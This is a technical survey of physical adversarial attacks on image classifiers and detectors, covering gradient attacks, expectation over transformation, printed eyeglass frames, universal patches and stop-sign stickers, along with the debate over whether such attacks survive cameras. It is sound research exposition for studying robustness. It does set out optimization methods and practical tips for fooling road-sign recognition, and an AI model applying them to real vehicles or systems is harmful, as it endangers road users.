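# Adversarial patches, projected light and shadows: physical attacks on image classifiers

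## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the camera

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "coffee mug". A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene in front of the camera, such as a sticker or a patch of light on a road sign, that makes the classifier mislabel an object a person would still recognise. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2016. Road signs are a common target because a self-driving car may act on them, and because an attacker with no control over the car's systems can still alter the objects it relies on, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues pointed out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

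Physical attacks grew out of work on digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the pixel values that the classifier receives. Digital attacks have been easy for more than a decade. Physical attacks are harder because the attacker's changes must pass through a printer or a lamp, the air, a lens and the camera's electronics before they reach the classifier.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. In the early layers of such a network, small filters slide across the image and each computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it; the final layer combines the results into one score per class. A last step, softmax, rescales the scores to positive numbers that add up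 to one, which people then treat as probabilities. If $f^k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, the label is the class with the highest score:

$$c(x) = \arg\max_k f^k(x)$$

Training sets a classifier's weights $\theta$ by reducing a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the scores for image $x$ match its correct label $y$. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, and it then shows how to change the image to raise the loss.

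### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image altered so that a network gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$, with every pixel staying in its valid range:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

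Computed perturbations made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classify photographs of unrelated things as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. In a test on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero.

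Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They also offered an explanation of why so small a step is enough. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the combined effect grows with the number of pixels. In their best-known demonstration, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, changed a network's label for a photograph.

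The limit $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Other attacks bound the $L_2$ norm (the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images) or the $L_0$ norm (the number of pixels that differ). Stronger attacks take many small steps where the fast method takes one, and after each step pull the perturbation back inside the bound. This is projected gradient descent, and to reach a chosen label $t$ under an $L_\infty$ bound it repeats

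$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), t)\big)$$

with step size $\alpha$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss measured against $t$. The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants the loss for $t$ to fall.

A perturbation of this kind consists of thousands of tiny adjustments, each close to the smallest difference the file can store. It works because the adjustments reach the network unchanged, but a camera alters all of them.

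### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Both formulas need the gradient, so they require access to the model's weights. An attack with that access is called white-box. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says that such a strong assumption is useful for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit images, each submission being a query, and look at the output. Some systems return a score for every class, which lets the attacker estimate the gradient by trial. Others return only the label, which makes the search slower. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to a web service, but with a real camera each query could require a new print and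 a new photograph, unless the attacker has a copy of the model to practise on.

An attacker without query access can still compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in their first experiments, but it was uneven. Across six small digit classifiers, examples that always worked on the model they were made for caused errors on the other models between 2% and 87% of the time.

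A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, so the success rates of the two are not comparable.

Attack success rates with different denominators are not comparable. Eykholt and colleagues counted an image only if the classifier correctly labeled the clean sign photographed from the same distance and angle, which keeps the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, divided by all the altered images they tested.

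### Detectors, and two small sign classifiers

A classifier labels an object that has already been found and cropped from the picture. A detector receives the whole scene, draws boxes around the objects in it and labels each box. Recognising traffic signs on a road requires both finding the sign and naming it, so an attack that works on a classifier won't necessarily work on a car. NIST regards detectors as harder to attack because the attacker has to beat the classification in many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once.

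Much of the evidence on road signs comes from two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built for their own experiments. They trained LISA-CNN on LISA, a collection of US traffic signs. LISA covers 47 sign types very unevenly, so they kept only the 17 most common; later versions usually have 16. The network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 0.74 million weights in a later implementation, which is tiny by current standards. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. This network has about 16.6 million weights and labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly. The team had no German stop signs to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in its training data with American ones.

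Both networks usually take a 32 by 32 pixel image of one cropped sign. A US stop sign is about 76 cm across, so even in a tight crop each pixel covers more than two centimetres of the sign.

These two models became the standard targets. In 2025, *Adversarial Universal Stickers* still described LISA-CNN as the most common model for the task and tested only that model.

 

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) assumes that its ideas should carry over to other models, but measurements by Pavlitska and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They found both standard networks markedly easier to attack than general-purpose ones. The training data also made a large difference. When they moved a camera towards a printed stop sign with an inconspicuous perturbation, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on LISA-CNN, the small network trained on US signs, but only 1.7% of the time on the same architecture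 trained on German signs.

### From the light source to the crop

The pixel values a camera records depend first on the light in the scene. A printed pattern only reflects light, so the same ink produces different pixel values under noon sun and a street lamp. Light that an attacker adds sums with the ambient light, so a brighter day weakens the attack by reducing the added light's share of the total.

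The surface material determines which colours are reflected. A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show, and with some error. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this for one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then computed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours the printer could reproduce. In simulation, this restriction strengthened the attack on three of six segmentation networks (models that label every pixel) and weakened it on some of the other models, so its effect depends on the model attacked.

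A sign looks narrower from the side and covers fewer pixels from far away. The decals of Shrestha and colleagues had 256 printed cells along a two-metre side, while one pixel of the aerial camera covered 5.6 cm of ground. Each pixel therefore recorded roughly the average of a block about seven cells wide and seven cells high. Any finer detail was lost before the network received the image.

The lens adds blur, and dirt on it hides part of the view. An attacker can also exploit differences between lenses. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed images on a monitor in front of a camera and computed perturbations meant to fool the classifier through one lens but not through another. The perturbations succeeded about 90% of the time through the intended lens and less than 10% through the other.

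The camera's sensor adds noise as it converts light into numbers, and it rounds those numbers to a limited set of levels. A change of one step in 255 easily disappears in this conversion. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that there is a physical limit on how faint a perturbation can be, and that it depends on the sensor. Most physical attacks use changes that people can see but that are meant to look innocent.

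An image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, turns the raw sensor data into a picture. It fills in the missing colours at each pixel, removes noise, corrects the white balance and adjusts contrast. Noise removal could also remove a perturbation that resembles noise. Phan and colleagues measured the effect of ISPs by adding perturbations directly to the raw data and passing it through four different ISPs to the same type of classifier. A perturbation computed for one ISP worked on 93.5% to 98.2% of images with that ISP. With a different ISP, it caused errors on 14.5% to 40.4% of images in eleven of the twelve pairings. The other pairing, at 94.3%, involved two closely related ISPs.

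The whole camera affects printed patterns too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed one well-known printed patch with six cameras, taking twenty pictures with each. The patch hid the wearer from a person detector in 35% of the pictures from a Canon and none from an iPhone. A patch they optimised against a simulated ISP reached 90% to 100% on all six cameras. Their own patch without the simulation reached 55% to 85%, so modelling the camera explains only part of the improvement.

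Finally, software crops the image to the object and resizes it to fit the network's input, which shifts and averages the pixels again. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their signs by hand so that the photographs would match the images used to compute the attack. With these crops, one sticker design had an average targeted success rate of 100% on LISA-CNN and 80% on GTSRB-CNN. With partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the rates were 70% and 60%.

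### What physical realizability asks for

In a digital attack, the attacker chooses $\delta$ and the network receives $x + \delta$. In a physical attack, the attacker chooses an action in the world instead, and the pixel values depend on that action, the scene and the camera. In *VIPA* (2026), a paper on projected light, the attacker picks an image for the projector, the light hits the scene, and a camera at some position captures the result. The classifier has to misclassify that captured image for the attack to succeed.

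A perturbation is physically realizable if an attacker can produce it with some available action and it still works after the camera captures it, across conditions the attacker does not control. The first requirement rules out many perturbations, such as digital changes to the sky behind a sign, which an attacker with a sticker cannot reproduce. The second rules out more, because a moving car's camera photographs the sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, in whatever weather there is.

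The camera also weakens the white-box assumption. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can compute gradients with respect to the pixels, but optimising the ink or projected light directly requires gradients through every step in between. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) states that its simulated changes of angle, size and brightness must all allow backpropagation. The modules in real image signal processors (ISPs) are proprietary and not differentiable, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the ISP and used that network's gradient. More often, attackers average over random changes of view and lighting (expectation over transformation, or EOT), penalise unprintable colours, and hope that the remaining steps do little to weaken the attack.

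Only photographs can show whether an attack that works in simulation also works in the physical world, and sometimes the results are inconclusive. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals and detected no effect on the victim model. But their test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the rate predicted from simulation was 12.1%. The physical attack may have failed, or the experiment may have been too small to detect its effect.

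The actions open to an attacker fall into a few families:

- print a pattern and place it on the object or in the scene
- project light onto the object
- interfere at the camera, by covering part of the lens or sending light into it
- block light, so that a shadow falls on the object
- redirect light that is already there, for example with a mirror

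## Whether adversarial examples survive being photographed, 2016 to 2017

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test of adversarial examples through a camera in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They computed perturbations for Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, from roughly straight ahead in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped each picture out of the photo, using QR codes in the corners of the sheet as guides. The researchers did nothing to make the perturbations more likely to survive printing and photography.

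"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared three attacks under the same bound $\varepsilon$, at most 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The "basic iterative" attack is a form of projected gradient descent with steps of size 1. The "least likely class" attack also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an airplane.

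Their main measure was the destruction rate. It starts from the images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and gives the fraction of them that it labels correctly again after printing and photographing. With $\varepsilon = 16$ they found:

| Attack | Altered files labelled correctly | Photos of altered prints labelled correctly | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
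|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

An iterative attack was the most effective on digital image files but the least effective on photographs of them. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler perturbations that iterative methods find, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that the camera disturbs. Their test on preselected images supports this explanation. They kept only images on which the digital attack succeeded with at least 80% confidence, which should have favoured the attacker. This selection helped the fast method, but the iterative attacks survived less often than on random images.

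They also applied simple distortions in software to see which part of the process made the attacks fail. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones.

The experiment showed that a printed perturbation could work, but only from one viewpoint. Any wrong label counted as a success, even for the attack aimed at a particular class. Some of the errors were not caused by the attack. In the fast-method test, the classifier mislabelled about 20% of the photographs of clean prints, compared with 64% of the altered ones.

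### Eyeglass frames designed for a printer

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed their perturbations from the start to be printed. They attacked face recognition, in which a network names the person in a photograph.

They found that changing the pixels of a whole face by an average of 1.7 levels fooled the network every time on digital files. Such faint changes would fail in print, because printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel. They therefore put strong colours on a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and changed the optimization in three ways.

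The first change was to look for one perturbation $r$ that worked across a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer. At each step the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on a face.

The second was a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

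A frame of one flat colour scores zero, and every abrupt change of colour raises the score. Cameras capture abrupt changes poorly, so a photograph reproduces a smooth pattern more accurately.

The third was the non-printability score. Let $P$ be the set of colours the printer can produce. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$,

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

Because this is a product, one exact match makes it zero; it is large only if $\hat p$ is far from the printable colours. The score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. To find $P$, the team printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 distinct colours to 30 representative ones. The full problem for impersonating person $t$ was then

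$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}(f(x+r), t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

with $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$ setting the weight of the two penalties.

Two networks failed to recognise three of the researchers in 80% to 100% of photographs of them wearing the printed frames, although one researcher needed larger frames against one of the networks. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the team required the network to be confident before accepting a match, the two least successful attempts failed in every photograph. All the photographs were taken in a room without exterior windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera.

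### The sceptics' case from distance and angle

Neither experiment moved the camera as much as a car moves when it approaches a sign. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement defeats the attack.

Researchers perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that predicts boxes and labels from a grid laid over the image. They allowed large changes of up to 51 levels per pixel value in the fast attack. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones.

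They also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors.

The argument is that if a perturbation works only over a narrow band of distances and angles, the network will classify most frames from an approaching car correctly, so a majority vote over recent frames will give the right label without any special defence inside the network. Fine patterns also fade with distance, so many of the earliest frames will be classified correctly.

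The experiments by Lu and colleagues gave only weak support to their argument. YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections left to suppress. All the perturbations came from methods designed for a single digital image, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. One of their results also contradicted their argument. A fast attack computed against a traffic-sign classifier cut detection to 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. They thought this was because the attack's pattern was coarser.

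### Why a coarse pattern survives

Take a flat grey area in which every pixel has the value 128, and add and subtract 8 in a checkerboard, so that neighbouring pixels read 136 and 120. Now halve the image in size by averaging each block of two by two pixels:

$$\frac{136 + 120 + 120 + 136}{4} = 128$$

The perturbation has vanished. A checkerboard of plus and minus 50 would vanish too, so making it stronger doesn't help.

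If each square of the checkerboard is instead eight pixels wide and the squares line up with the averaging blocks, every block lies inside one square and its average is still 136 or 120. The smaller image has squares four pixels wide at full strength. Two more halvings reduce each square to a single pixel, and a fourth erases the pattern. Both checkerboards change every pixel by 8, so any bound $\varepsilon$ that allows one also allows the other.

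Rescaling is still a problem for printed patches, and Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that researchers have paid little attention to it. To address this, they group pixels into larger areas of one colour while computing the patch.

### Expectation over transformation

OpenAI replied to the July paper within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed that standard adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to raise the classifier's score for "tabby cat" above its score for "desktop computer", the attacker's chosen label. He then showed that an attacker could optimize the image to keep fooling the classifier when enlarged. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described the method,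 called expectation over transformation (EOT).

An ordinary targeted attack looks for the perturbation that gives label $t$ the highest probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \log f^t(x+\delta)$$

In the world, some transformation $\tau$ comes between the altered image and the classifier, such as a rotation or a change of size. The classifier receives $\tau(x+\delta)$. The attacker cannot know $\tau$ in advance, but can choose a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of plausible transformations and maximize the average over it:

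$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ \log f^t(\tau(x+\delta)) \big]$$

The distribution does not depend on $\delta$, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. A random sample of $n$ transformations gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_\delta \, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ \log f^t(\tau(x+\delta)) \big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\delta \log f^t(\tau_i(x+\delta))$$

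The program draws new transformations at every step and otherwise runs projected gradient descent as before. The checkerboard example shows why this helps. When $\tau$ halves the image by averaging, all four pixels in a block receive the same gradient, so that sample pushes them in the same direction and adds nothing to a pattern that the averaging would erase.

The same idea gives a formal statement of physical realizability. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the attacker, such as the patterns a given printer can produce. Let $\omega$ stand for the conditions outside the attacker's control, drawn from a distribution $\Omega$, and let $I(a, \omega)$ be the image that reaches the classifier. The attacker solves

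$$\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega} \big[ \log f^t(I(a,\omega)) \big]$$

and the attack is physically realizable at level $q$ if the chosen action satisfies

$$a \in A \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[ c(I(a,\omega)) = t \big] \ge q$$

The non-printability score helps keep $a$ close to $A$. EOT replaces $\Omega$, which nobody knows exactly, with a distribution the attacker can simulate.

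Athalye and Sutskever tested expectation over transformation (EOT) by trying to make Inception v3 label a picture of a cat as an "oil filter" at every magnification from 1 to 5. Ordinary projected gradient descent worked only at the original size. Optimizing for five fixed sizes worked at those sizes but failed at others in between. EOT, which sampled sizes from the whole range, worked throughout it.

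3D-printed adversarial objects followed in October 2017, when Athalye's research group, labsix, announced them in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*. A later version of the EOT paper reported the measurements. The attack now changed the colouring of an object's surface, using a renderer to simulate how the object would look from different viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. Most of the remaining photographs also got a wrong label, often a related one such as "revolver" or "coffee". The printer's colours were noticeably inaccurate, but the simulation had included random colour errors, and the perturbation tolerated them.

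This answered the objection about angle better than the one about distance. The simulation allowed any rotation, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas the distance between a car and a sign changes by a factor of ten if the car first sees the sign at 50 metres and passes it at 5.

### The dispute moves to detectors

Eykholt and colleagues had altered stop signs with posters and stickers to fool small sign classifiers. In the sceptics' next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors on the published photographs and videos of these signs: YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes and then classifies their contents. Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. The paper gives no detection rates, on the grounds that the effect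 was too strong to need a significance test.

Lu and colleagues blamed the close cropping, which removes most of the effect of distance before the image reaches the classifier. A detector rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled when it reaches the classifying stage. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings.

They also raised a theoretical puzzle. If one pattern fools a network across a range of distances and two viewing angles, the network's errors must form a continuous family with three parameters, and it was unclear to them why training would produce such orderly errors. They thought it more likely that close cropping had removed the variation. The turtle, announced the same month, counts against that as a general explanation, because the network kept mislabeling it as the photographer walked around it.

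Their test also depended on transfer, because the stickers had been optimized against a small classifier rather than YOLO. The stickers' failure therefore showed little about what an attack designed for YOLO could do. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, December 2017) describes new stickers computed against a version of YOLO. In the team's video, YOLO detected the stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames, though the note gives no counts. The team had to simulate more conditions than for a classifier, including different positions of the sign in the picture.

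In the same month, three of the four sceptics published an attack of their own, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They filmed approaches to real stop signs and made patterns to minimize Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 of the videos. This method is close to EOT but uses recorded views instead of simulated ones. All three patterns worked when inserted digitally into new videos. When printed and fixed to a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, kept the sign undetected in a drive-by video, although poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

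By the end of 2017 both sides had fooled a detector with a physical sign, and the sceptics' remaining objection was how much the sign had to change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* found that tiny changes could fool a detector in a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign drastically. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, also used conspicuous patterns. It argued that people would probably notice them but would still recognise a stop sign.

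### Conditions outside the sample

EOT optimizes only for the transformations the attacker samples. The final version of the EOT paper states that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Even within that distribution, a perturbation can do well overall but fail at a particular distance, because the method maximizes an average.

The wider the range of sampled conditions, the harder it is to find a perturbation within the allowed strength, because it has to work under all of them at once. In the extreme case where the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) simulates only effects with justified ranges, such as perspective changes of up to 35 degrees, because overly complex transformations make the optimization hard to complete.

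A simulation can also get the physical steps wrong. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches inserted digitally lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed patches lowered it only to 0.90. The paper attributes the difference to printing errors and to pixel values that fluctuated even under controlled conditions.

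An attacker can avoid some of this guesswork by using the real printer and camera during the optimization. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, did this when they repeated Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with six images and a newer classifier. At each step they printed the images, photographed them with an iPhone and measured the loss on the photographs. They then updated the files as if printing and photographing had changed nothing, which gives roughly the right direction for each pixel. With a bound of only 4 levels, the classifier got none of the six photographs right, compared with three for an ordinary iterative attack and five for the clean prints. The experiment used 113 printouts, one printer and one phone.

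## Printed patches and stickers, from 2017

Faint changes spread over a whole picture rarely survive a camera, and an attacker cannot repaint everything the camera sees. An attacker who accepts a visible change can avoid both problems with a printed patch. The attacker picks one small region, changes it as strongly as ink allows and leaves the rest of the scene alone. A patch limits how many pixels differ (the $L_0$ norm) but not how much each pixel changes.

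### One patch for any scene

Earlier physical attacks each altered one particular thing, such as a face, a turtle or a sign. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues set out to design a sticker that an attacker could compute once, share online and place next to any object to make a classifier report a chosen class.

Their program draws a photograph $x$ from a training set, a location $l$ within it, and a transformation $t$, which sets the patch's scale and rotation. It transforms the patch $p$ and pastes it over the photograph at $l$, replacing the pixels underneath. The result is written $A(p,x,l,t)$. The program then adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the classifier's score for the target class $\hat y$, and repeats the process with new random draws. Averaged over all the draws, the problem is

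$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t} \big[ \log f^{\hat y}(A(p,x,l,t)) \big]$$

The method extends expectation over transformation by also averaging over photographs. The background changes at every step, so the patch cannot depend on any particular scene.

The team attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet. They computed some patches against a single model and one against all five together. To measure transfer, they computed another against four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. For each patch size, they digitally inserted the patch at random places in 400 test images. The computed patches fooled the classifiers far more often than the toaster picture did.

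Success depended heavily on the size of the patch. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box result as about 90% success once the patch covers about 10% of the image. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%.

These percentages are larger than they may sound. Many ImageNet classifiers take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500, so it covers

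$$\frac{2{,}500}{50{,}176} \approx 5\%$$

A square patch must be about 71 by 71 pixels to cover 10% of the image, and about 132 by 132 to cover 35%. For a printed sticker, the share also depends on the camera's distance. A square sticker 10 cm wide fills 10% of a square picture when the picture spans about 32 cm of the scene, and 2.5% when the camera is twice as far away.

For the physical test, the team printed the patch computed against all five models on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16, one of the five, labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team did not report a success rate over many photographs. They also tried the sticker on a commercial phone app whose model they had not seen, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.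 They had not penalised unprintable colours, which may partly explain the weak result. They advised readers to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. The paper claims that an attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, but the physical evidence for this is much weaker than the toaster demonstration suggests.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues restricted the perturbation to the sign itself. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), solves

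$$\arg\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS(M \cdot \delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ is a grid with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises unprintable colours. The third is the loss for the target label $y^*$, averaged over pictures $x_i$ of the sign. The transformation $T_i$ moves the perturbation with the sign, so that it tilts when the sign tilts. The team created some of the variation in the pictures synthetically, but also used real photographs from different distances and angles because a simulation may miss physical effects. The poster attacks used 34 of these photographs.

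To choose the mask, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign while penalising its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty drives most changes to zero and leaves the rest concentrated in a few places. They put rectangles over those places and recomputed the perturbation. Against LISA-CNN, this produced black and white bars, which they hoped people would take for vandalism.

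The laboratory test used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, a phone in a car recorded the approach from about 250 feet (76 metres) away, at up to 20 mph. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier output the target label.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Intended error | Laboratory positions | Drive-by frames |
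|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, faint changes over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Stop to speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | Stop to speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not tested |
| Black and white bars | LISA-CNN | Stop to speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Bars computed for the second network | GTSRB-CNN | Stop to speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Poster, faint changes to the arrow only | LISA-CNN | Right turn to stop | 11 of 15 | not tested |

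The drive-by percentages come from every tenth frame of two consecutive videos, but the paper doesn't say how many frames that was. A rate of 84.8% requires at least 33 frames, with 28 successes. At 30 frames a second, two approaches at 20 mph would yield about 50 sampled frames, and slower ones would yield more. The sample is therefore dozens of frames from one car park, where a team member held the sign. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not independent trials.

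Most of the drive-by failures came within about 5 feet of the sign, too late for a car to react. The team estimated that a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop, and all 15 laboratory positions were closer to the sign than that. Only the videos cover the distances at which such a car would have to start braking.

The team also adjusted the stickers by hand. Resizing the photographs mixed the white bars with neighbouring colours, so they made all the stickers larger than computed. They switched to photo paper because ordinary paper looked too dark on camera. Both changes improved the results, but an attacker would need a test sign and a copy of the classifier to make them. Some margins were still small, such as at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The success rates also depend on the hand-cropping described earlier.

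### Patches that leave the object uncovered

The bars on a stop sign hide some of its lettering, which might explain part of their effect. Karmon and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their own patches by placing them near the corners of the image, away from the main object. They attacked Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered about 2% of a 299 by 299 image.

A patch computed for one photograph and one position worked well there, but moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. The team then drew a random photograph and position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and produced patches for 14 target classes. On 100 new photographs, with the patch in the bottom right corner, the target class was the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts.

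That figure is for patches with ordinary pixel values. The team also tried values outside the range an image can contain, which they compared to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. Those patches reached 89%, but nobody can print them. "Baseball" was an easy target class and "volcano" a hard one, perhaps because a small patch can imitate a local texture better than a large overall shape. Nearly every patch failed on photographs of academic gowns.

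Karmon and colleagues' patch could be much smaller than the toaster sticker, covering 2% of the image rather than 10%, largely because they did not print it or vary its scale or rotation. The difference gives a rough idea of how much larger a patch needs to be to tolerate changes of view, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

### Why a small region can outweigh the rest of the image

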